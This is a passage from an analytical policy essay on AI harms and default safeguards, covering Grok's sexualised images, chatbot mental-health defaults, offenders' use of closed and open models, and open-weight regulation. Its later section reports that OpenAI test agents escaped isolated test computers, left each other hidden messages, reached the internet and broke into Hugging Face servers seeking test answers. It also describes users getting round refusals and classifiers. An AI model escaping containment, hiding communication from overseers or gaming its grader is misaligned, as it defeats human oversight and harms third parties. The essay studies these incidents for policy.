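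Reports differ on how many images the specialist sites produced. Bloomberg's article, which ran in The Star as *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), reports an average of 79 new images an hour for the other top five websites. TechSpot took this to mean 79 for all five combined, but it could equally mean 79 each. Grok's rate was 85 times the five sites' combined rate on the first reading and 17 times on the second.

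Either way, the ratio probably exaggerates Grok's share of everything people made. Ten million visits a month is about 13,000 an hour. If half the visits to those ten sites had each produced one picture, the sites would have matched Grok, so the figure of 79 almost certainly excludes what their users made in private. The pictures also differed, since the sites specialise in nudity and Grok's public account mostly produced images of people in revealing clothes.

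The comparison does show how much reached the public. According to Conger and colleagues, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos held 43,000 at its peak in 2023. Grok's account posted more sexualised pictures than that in a single day, often directly below the woman's own photo, where her friends and followers could see them.

The Grok episode was close to an experiment because the ability already existed and the main change was who had it readily available. But Musk's post advertised the feature to a huge audience just as use took off, and people copied what they saw others doing. A quiet release might have produced a much smaller surge. Some requests also came from people who wanted pictures of themselves. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* noted that adult performers seeking attention made up a sizable part of the visible feed. The Center for Countering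 Digital Hate classified images without examining the prompts behind them, so its count of 3 million includes an unknown number of images that the subject had agreed to.

Even allowing generously for this, hundreds of thousands of the pictures must have been of people who had not agreed. Most of the users who requested the pictures had probably never visited a specialist site, though no one has surveyed them. They count as ordinary users because they had very few safeguards to get around.

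### What the restrictions changed

On 8 or 9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. About a week later, X said it had stopped the account from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* describes that block as worldwide, while X blocked newly generated images of this kind only where they were illegal.

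When AI Forensics checked again on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10 percent of Grok's pictures showed people in minimal clothing, down from 53 percent. The total number of pictures also fell, so the number of sexualised images fell more steeply than their share. Verified users, who pay for their accounts, had made 22 percent of the pictures before the change, so if they had carried on as before and everyone else had stopped, the charge alone would have cut the total by 78 percent. The fee stopped many people, though it was too small to stop a determined user.

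Some of the decline would have happened anyway. Indicator had predicted in the first days that the craze would fade, and there was no similar network where Grok kept its old settings for comparison. But when a fad fades by itself, the sexualised share does not usually fall from half to a tenth within two weeks, so the restrictions very likely caused much of the decline.

They did much less on Grok's own website and app, where pictures are private by default. AI Forensics examined about 2,000 conversations there and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. In June 2026, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reported a WIRED investigation that found sexualised fakes of well-known women still appearing. Users had learned to describe what they wanted indirectly. Reuters also found Grok making such images when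 told the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were also using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make bikini edits of women's photos. Those companies treated such pictures as a fault to fix, whereas xAI had launched a "Spicy Mode" for adult content in August 2025. *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* (Bell, 2026) reported that adult uses made up "well over half" of Grok's traffic. A firm with that much traffic to lose from a strict default has a reason to keep the default permissive wherever it can, as the banks did with overdrafts.

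Meanwhile, the specialist sites grew. ISD's *Mapping the ’Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) identified 181 of them, with over 40 million unique visitors a month. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the ten most popular had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, nearly four times the figure for ten leading sites a year earlier, though the two groups of ten may not contain the same sites. Some of the new visitors may have started on X and moved to these sites when that route closed, but the sites were also advertising heavily, and nobody has traced where their users came from.

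### Where the legal cases stand

Governments reacted quickly. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general began an inquiry on 14 January. X changed the default in response to government pressure and public outcry, before any regulator had reached a decision.

The formal cases have been slow. Ofcom opened one on 12 January under Britain's Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator narrowed the case in October to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had also found gaps in X's age checks for pornography, which were unrelated to Grok, and X fixed them. Ofcom has made no finding on the main question and plans another update before the end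 of the year.

The European Commission opened the European Union's case two weeks later (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X has published three yearly risk reports, none of which assesses Grok. She argues that Grok is part of X's service, or at least a related system, and that a platform should not be free to leave it out. As of 3 December the Commission had not decided the case.

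The UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act both have trouble covering Grok outside X. Ofcom determined in February that xAI itself was beyond its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. AI Forensics noted in January that the Digital Services Act did not cover Grok's own website and apps. Grok stayed most permissive where these laws did not apply, but publicity may explain this as well as the law does, because Grok's posts on X were public.

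Privacy law may go further by requiring protection from the start. Canada's privacy commissioner provisionally concluded that xAI might have broken federal law by not building in adequate protection, and had seen no evidence that the later restrictions worked. InternetUA also reports that SpaceX, by then xAI's parent company, had set aside $530 million for legal claims, some over Grok.

The EU's newest rule, in force under the AI Act since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material, no matter who develops the system. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. On the morning the ban took effect, Mantzarlis and his colleague Benjamin Shultz checked the ten most visited specialist sites and could still open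 nine of them from Germany and Italy. They also tested ten sites with an AI-generated portrait. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude for free.

One day is too soon to judge a ban, but the result supports an objection to focusing on big companies. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue that the EU's strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of this harm occurs on small sites, many of them offshore. They searched for all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 sites known for such material. Fifty members, including 46 women, were depicted there or associated with the material in some way. The search did not cover X, so it does not show how the harm divides between small sites and large platforms. In one week of pictures from X, AI Forensics found over 350 public figures, about a third of them politicians, though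 not always in sexualised pictures.

Rules on large platforms and rules on specialist sites are probably both necessary. A duty on X protects people from pictures that strangers make on impulse and post publicly, but someone who has decided to make a fake of a particular woman will find a specialist site.

### People in distress

The evidence on chatbots and mental health comes mainly from OpenAI, the company with the most users. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A similar share showed signs of heavy emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

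These are small shares of a very large number. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was 1.2 million people. If the share has stayed the same, then with today's 1.2 billion users it would be

0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1.8 million people a week

The sum joins figures from different dates and is only an illustration. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare enough to be hard to detect and count. The sum estimates how many people receive the developer's default response at a moment when that response may matter a great deal. It is not evidence that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress. In American government surveys, more than 1 percent of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with a billion users will have many such people among them.

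OpenAI changed that default in the same month. It had worked with more than 170 clinicians to define good responses, such as encouraging people to contact a crisis line or someone they trust, and it trained a new version of its GPT-5 model on them. It reported three results for conversations about suicide and self-harm:

- In real use, responses that fell short of its standard became 65 percent less common.
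- In a set of deliberately difficult test conversations, the share that met the standard rose from 77 to 91 percent, so failures fell by about 61 percent.
- When clinicians compared the new model's answers with those of GPT-4o, an older model, they found 52 percent fewer bad ones.

All three measurements come from OpenAI and assess what the model wrote, not its effects on readers. Clinicians grading the same answer agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the grading standard is somewhat uncertain. Still, all three methods showed an improvement, and it reached hundreds of millions of people without their having to do anything.

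Some users did try to avoid the safer default. Many people loved GPT-4o's warm and flattering manner, and when OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025, they protested until the company restored it for paying customers. By January 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, only 0.1 percent of users were still choosing it each day. By this measure *k*, the share of users who keep the default, appears very high, but free users could not choose GPT-4o. The users who did choose it may also have been the most attached to the chatbot, so the safer default may have missed some of the people it would have helped most.

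OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in very long conversations, which are more likely to involve lonely or troubled people. In October, it said that its new model stayed over 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations.

The line between ordinary and determined users is also less clear here than for trucks or films. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT often pointed him to help but that he got past its refusals by giving an innocent reason for his questions. OpenAI denies responsibility and says he broke its terms of use. A teenager in crisis who rewords a question has technically bypassed a safeguard, but he is the person it is meant to protect, so a default that one sentence can bypass is too weak for this purpose.

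### Protections for teenagers

The best evidence on default protections for teenagers comes from Instagram, because its owner, Meta, has tried both optional and automatic protections. It first offered a supervision tool that parents had to set up. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had it switched on by the end of 2022. In September 2024 Meta began moving teenagers into restricted accounts automatically, and in April 2025 it said that 97 percent of those aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions. Under-16s need a parent's permission to loosen them, so this default is harder to change than most.

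The protections can be ineffective even when *k* is high. In September 2025 researchers and campaigners, including the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, published tests of 47 of Instagram's safety features for teenagers and judged 30 ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings. The 97 percent also leaves out teenagers whom Instagram takes for adults. Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of British children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had given an age of 18 or over.

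In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT that work only if a parent and child link their accounts. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and account details, and to apply a stricter version by default to those it estimates are under 18. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

The system misses some minors even when they don't try to fool it. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point classified about 12 percent of minors as adults. If 100 million minors used ChatGPT in a week, that error rate would leave 12 million of them without the protection. OpenAI can lower the rate by treating more doubtful cases as children, but then more adults have to submit a selfie or use a restricted product. Even with a 12 percent error rate, the default covers far more teenagers than a control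 that parents have to turn on. Misjudged ages also weaken laws such as California's SB 243, which requires break reminders only for users known to be minors.

### What open-weight models change

For many AI dangers, the argument for binding closed developers weakens as open-weight models catch up, but the open-weight lag hardly matters for people in distress. A chatbot does not need frontier abilities to encourage someone's despair, and open-weight models from 2024 could already hold such a conversation. A rule on closed developers therefore does not delay access to this ability, and nearly all its value comes from changing the default. It can still protect most people, because someone who wants to talk in the middle of the night will open the app already on their phone. Hardly anyone who gets a suggestion to call a crisis line will respond by downloading a model and finding a computer to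 run it on. In this respect, such users are more like the British households whose gas supply became safer than like people dependent on opioids.

Sexualised images are a harder case because people can already make them with open models. At least two of the sites that Mantzarlis and Shultz examined send users' photos to a model labelled Qwen, the name of a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A rule that bound only developers of closed models would not affect these sites, but it could still stop a chatbot from offering the same capability to everyone on a social network.

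A popular companion app built on an unrestricted open-weight model would weaken the case in both areas. Its users would need no technical skill, and to them it would be another default. Teenagers already have some reason to look for one. Character.AI, a leading companion service, stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters in November 2025, and those who had grown attached to a character may well have gone elsewhere.

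Even a fairly small new app could cancel the benefit of safeguards on the main chatbots. Suppose the safeguards prevent 60 percent of the harm to vulnerable users, and those who leave for the new app suffer five times as much harm as they did before any safeguards. If 5 percent leave, the formula for bypass and displacement gives a 37 percent fall in total harm. If 13 percent leave, the benefit disappears. These figures are invented, but they show why a regulator should track where the most troubled users go as well as how many people stay.

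Like other apps, this one would have a company behind it that governments can regulate. To become popular with teenagers, it would also need a place in Apple's and Google's app stores, which do not always enforce their own rules. In January 2026 both companies kept offering Grok's app although their policies prohibit such content, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. They had removed similar apps from smaller developers. Now that the new European ban is in force, the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta what they are doing to keep undressing tools from spreading.

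## AI harms that need only a few determined people

People planning a serious cyberattack or trying to make a biological weapon, and groups that make and trade images of child sexual abuse, look for a tool that will do the job rather than use whatever app is already on their phones. A few people cause most of the harm in these cases, so *m* in the formula for bypass is very large. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and that thousands of versions without them are already in circulation.

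One would therefore expect serious offenders to have left the closed developers' services by now. Many of them have not.

### Which models offenders use

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most notable misuse of Claude that the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. The offenders included suspected state spies, extortion gangs and a lone political activist. They used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse Anthropic found of its stronger Fable and Mythos models was one case of distillation.

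Some of these people went to a lot of trouble to use Claude. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked 42 organisations, mostly European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist ran the whole campaign on stolen API keys, which let a program use a paid AI service and charge it to the key owner's account. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion gang, also used keys they had taken from their victims. Another criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in four days to try to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. They could all have downloaded an open-weight model for free, though they would have needed somewhere to run it.

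Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in May that state-backed and criminal hackers were still using commercial models. They ran software that pools many accounts to get round usage limits and bans and to gain access to premium versions. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that by September attackers were also stealing access to paid AI services. Even the underground market depends on the big developers. Google found in February that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed.

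People who misuse a closed model often use other models too. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) noted that the people the company banned increasingly seemed to combine several models, and the 2026 report of the same name added that they may use different ones at different stages of an operation. In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so the surveillance continued after Anthropic banned the account.

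Even determined people evidently care about convenience and quality, which gives developers of closed models a chance to catch them and sometimes to limit what they get. In May 2026 Anthropic found that a researcher in a country where it does not offer Claude was using it to plan bird flu experiments, including changes that might help the virus spread among mammals. Anthropic's classifiers had blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher had turned to the weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mainly clerical. The researcher had got round the ban on users in that country, but the classifiers still reduced how much help Claude gave.

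In another of Anthropic's biological cases, a platform that served dozens of life scientists in blocked countries used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. Anthropic does not say that any of these scientists meant harm, and much of their work could also help in developing vaccines. The cases show how easily skilled people get round controls on access, but they provide little evidence about what a bioterrorist would do.

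People who make sexual images of children have relied much more on open models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them taken down, reported in 2023 that offenders on a dark-web forum favoured open image generators they could run on their own computers. The charity counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. In January 2026 it found sexual images of girls on a dark-web forum that appeared to come from Grok, whose loose settings had just drawn worldwide attention. The charity said the person who posted them had then used a different company's tool to make worse material.

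These offenders have less reason than hackers to put up with a closed service. Open image generators have been good enough for their purposes for years, so a better closed model offers them little. The images themselves are also illegal, and a company that finds them may report the user to the police, whereas a hacker's request for help with code often looks like ordinary programming.

### What the companies cannot see

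The company reports are all biased toward misuse that the companies can observe. Anthropic can watch people using Claude, and OpenAI can watch people using ChatGPT, but neither can see what someone does with a model on a private computer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, so the study leaves out anyone it failed to catch. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3 percent of the banned accounts had used AI to write malware, but the firm also warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

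Investigators can occasionally learn something from the attack itself. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal group's program for exploiting a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. Google recognised an AI's work from the code's textbook formatting and invented severity score, but did not believe the group had used Gemini. If the group had planned to use the program only on its own computers, perhaps no AI company would have known about it.

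The Internet Watch Foundation's evidence has a different bias, because it comes from places where offenders share images and so misses anyone who makes them and keeps them private. So the reports establish that many serious offenders use mainstream closed services, but nobody knows what share do.

### The case for buying time

The best argument for requiring developers of closed models to guard against these harms is that safeguards could delay them, even if no one keeps a default. If safeguards on closed models make most offenders wait for an open-weight model to catch up, software makers and governments can use that time to prepare.

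In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), Scott Alexander, who blogs about AI risk among other things, estimates that open-weight models are about six months behind closed ones and expects that to continue. He sees this lag as a reason for patience. He thinks open weights probably won't be sustainable in the long run, but he would not spend effort on banning them now.

His reasoning is mainly political. He thinks governments hate to prepare for disasters and tend to overreact after them, so campaigners should push for early action only where the first warning would come too late. He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that category, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. He doesn't include criminal hacking, where he expects open-weight models to cause billions of dollars of damage before governments panic and ban them. Until then, people who think open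 models will help defenders more than attackers have a chance to prove it, although he would be shocked if they succeeded.

Bioterrorism worries him more, but he notes that the median attack by a non-state group, among those Wikipedia lists, killed no one. He also expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small AI-assisted attack would lead to a ban before anyone could carry out a huge one.

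The median is not very reassuring, since the fear is about the worst attack and not the typical one. Alexander himself names what he considers the strongest counterargument: attempts are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning. Suppose AI-assisted attacks happen at random, *a* times a year on average, and the dangerous period between small and huge effects lasts *t* years. Then

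chance of no warning = e^(−*at*)

Over a one-year period, the chance of no warning is 37 percent with one attack a year and about 2 percent with four. Both sets of figures are invented, but they show how much that chance depends on the number of attempts. Alexander expects attempts to become more common as they become easier, and thinks hacking will alarm governments anyway.

A ban also works only on models that nobody has released yet. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that developers cannot recall published weights. If someone used an open-weight model in a small attack, other people would still have copies of it after the ban. Waiting for such an attack before imposing a ban is therefore fairly safe if the model could not have helped with a much larger attack, but very unsafe if it could.

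### Policing access or regulating open weights

Stout would concentrate on the companies that provide access to models. They can see who opens accounts, how customers pay and what patterns their requests follow long before a regulator can, so he thinks they can prevent misuse most cheaply. He would leave open weights alone, because anyone can copy them for almost nothing and American sanctions restrict dealings with a company, not downloading a free file. In his view, export controls on technology delay its spread at best.

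Stout also regards open models as part of the defence. A $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, but a free model that runs locally could look for phishing messages or check a computer's logs. He points out that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released the automated security systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source for a similar reason.

The threat reports support Stout's choice of target, since so many offenders still rely on companies that could stop them. But the biology platform's quick return suggests that some offenders will get around efforts to police access, and those efforts cannot stop someone who runs a model at home. His proposal would achieve less as more offenders move to open models.

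In July 2026 more than a hundred companies signed an open letter in support of open weights. Alexander lists Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face among them. The signatories argue that criminals will get these models whatever the law says, and that everyone else needs them for protection. Some, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on, have an obvious commercial interest. But OpenAI, which earns most of its money from closed models, also signed. Anthropic did not. It said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", but according to Alexander, the industry expects open models to be dangerously good at hacking within a year.

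The signatories' best example came that same month. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers, its staff responded using a Chinese model on their own servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). A victim that runs a model in-house does not need another company's permission to use it, or have to send that company logs full of passwords. Few organisations know as much about running AI models as Hugging Face does, and a small hospital could download the same model but have no staff who knew how to use it.

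MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers of open models should have the same duties as other developers. He wrote the article for Tech Policy Press in August, in response to the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews, which apparently left out open-weight models. Meta had released Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing version 1.1 but not version 1.2.

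He answers the two usual objections. The first is that safeguards on open models are pointless because users can remove them. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by distilling or retraining them, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out. His reply holds up well for ordinary users but is weaker for determined attackers, because the developer of a closed model can still notice them and cut them off.

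The second objection is that nobody could enforce a ban on a dangerous open model. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach both kinds of company. A ban would push the model onto the black markets that sell stolen credit cards and illegal drugs. Making a model less convenient might deter quite a few offenders, given the trouble some took to keep using Claude. A ban would not stop a well-funded group from getting a copy abroad and buying its own hardware. To address the foreign part of the problem, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China, using access to the American market as a bargaining tool.

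Özcan and colleagues would set stricter conditions for release as models become more capable, and might eventually allow only verified users to access the weights of the most dangerous models. They also want more research on safeguards that survive attempts to remove them, but acknowledge that critics think current methods either make models less useful or are too easy to defeat.

One test that suits open models well is to train a version to carry out malicious tasks before release, to find out what the model could do if misused. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss model in 2025. It decided that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than models already available and released it. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If each new model only has to avoid being much more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a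 large increase in danger.

Even strong supporters of openness accept some testing. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) opposes restrictions based on speculative risks, partly because they would leave everyone dependent on a few large firms. But it would accept a law requiring frontier developers to get an outside evaluation before release and to record why they went ahead. The main dispute is over what should happen to an open model that fails the evaluation.

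### A danger without users

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could attack software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the damage to an internal research model. OpenAI (2026) had already said it never meant to release this model.

To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had reduced the safeguards that its customers' versions have. The agents worked on isolated computers with no internet access, except that they could install software packages through an internal service. According to OpenAI, events then went as follows:

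1. In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving one another messages in the package service. They also found a way to reach the internet through it.
2. On 4 July their activity crashed the service. Security staff rebuilt it, which wiped the messages, and OpenAI resumed the tests.
3. By 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and to get online.
4. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had accidentally exposed on the internet. Over the next few days, agents used these and some previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, where they hoped to find answers to the test.
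5. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had also gained control of one of its own research clusters. It made the connection with Hugging Face the next day, four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

The agents obtained a limited amount of Hugging Face's private data. Many did not need it, because they already had the answers that OpenAI's grading software would accept. They had read a public description of the test and wrongly concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answers. The difficulty of the tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the break-in.

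OpenAI had missed several chances to stop this. In late May, a team had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled the July crash did not realise how important that was. The company also had a system that monitors a model's written reasoning, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

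This is OpenAI's own account, though the company consulted the security firm CrowdStrike. The research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour.

A rule about what customers receive would not have prevented the break-in. ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software were already much safer, and in later tests they could cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A duty to monitor and contain tests might well have prevented the break-in, and a duty to pass on early warnings inside the company could also have helped. Both duties would be just as justified if OpenAI had no customers, so they should apply to the firms with the most capable models, whatever their market share.

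OpenAI has since adopted some of these duties voluntarily. It now monitors the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. Staff who receive the most serious alerts should pause the work unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But a company can drop its own rules, and the law has gaps. California's SB 53 counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, although another clause covers some cases where a model deceives its developer.

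Other developers have had similar trouble. MacCarthy mentions that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because of a testing contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Researchers also reported that Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. A duty on Moonshot would make its own tests safer, but once it has published the weights, anyone can run the model carelessly and have the same accident.

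### What the disagreement is about

How much people could achieve during the lag matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose defenders fix a fraction *f* of the remaining serious flaws in important software each month. After *t* months

share of flaws fixed = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*t*

If defenders fix a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, they remove 34 percent in four months and 57 percent in eight. If they fix a fifth each month, they remove 59 percent in four months, so doubling their speed helps about as much as doubling their time. These rates are invented for illustration. Anyone who expects defenders to waste the extra time will see little point in a rule that provides it. One way to use the time is to find weaknesses before attackers do, and OpenAI lets security teams apply for special access to its models for this purpose. Biology has fewer quick fixes. Companies that make DNA to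 order can screen requests more strictly within months, but a new vaccine usually takes much longer.

The lag may also be harder to protect than it looks. Anthropic found in its own research that distilling a frontier model can give the copy dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the answers it learns from barely cover those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If so, blocking dangerous questions would not be enough to keep followers behind.

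People also disagree about how much harm one person can do. Alexander can accept some hacking because he expects governments to step in well before the internet collapses, but his case for waiting would fail if a single early attack could kill thousands. Individual hackers are becoming able to do more damage. Anthropic found individuals running attacks that a year earlier would have needed a skilled team. Otto reported in November 2026, in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, that the hackers' tools worked without human help, though they left many traces for investigators. There is no comparable evidence that AI has yet enabled anyone to carry out a biological attack.

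Finally, the open letter's argument depends on whether defences reach the people who need them. Most victims of hacking are ordinary users and small organisations, who keep the protection that comes with their products. Few will install an open-weight model to guard their computers, but many would benefit if Microsoft, Apple or Google used AI to find flaws and sent out the fixes automatically. In a small example from Google Threat Intelligence Group, a malicious Android program called PROMPTSPY used Gemini to operate a victim's phone and could stop its owner from uninstalling it. Google's malware scanner, which is on by default on phones with Google Play Services, now blocks the known versions.

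The attacks in Anthropic's report mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and outdated software. A rule requiring leading software firms to turn on automatic updates and stronger logins by default might therefore prevent more of this damage than any rule on AI models. Attackers would have fewer ways in, whichever model they used.
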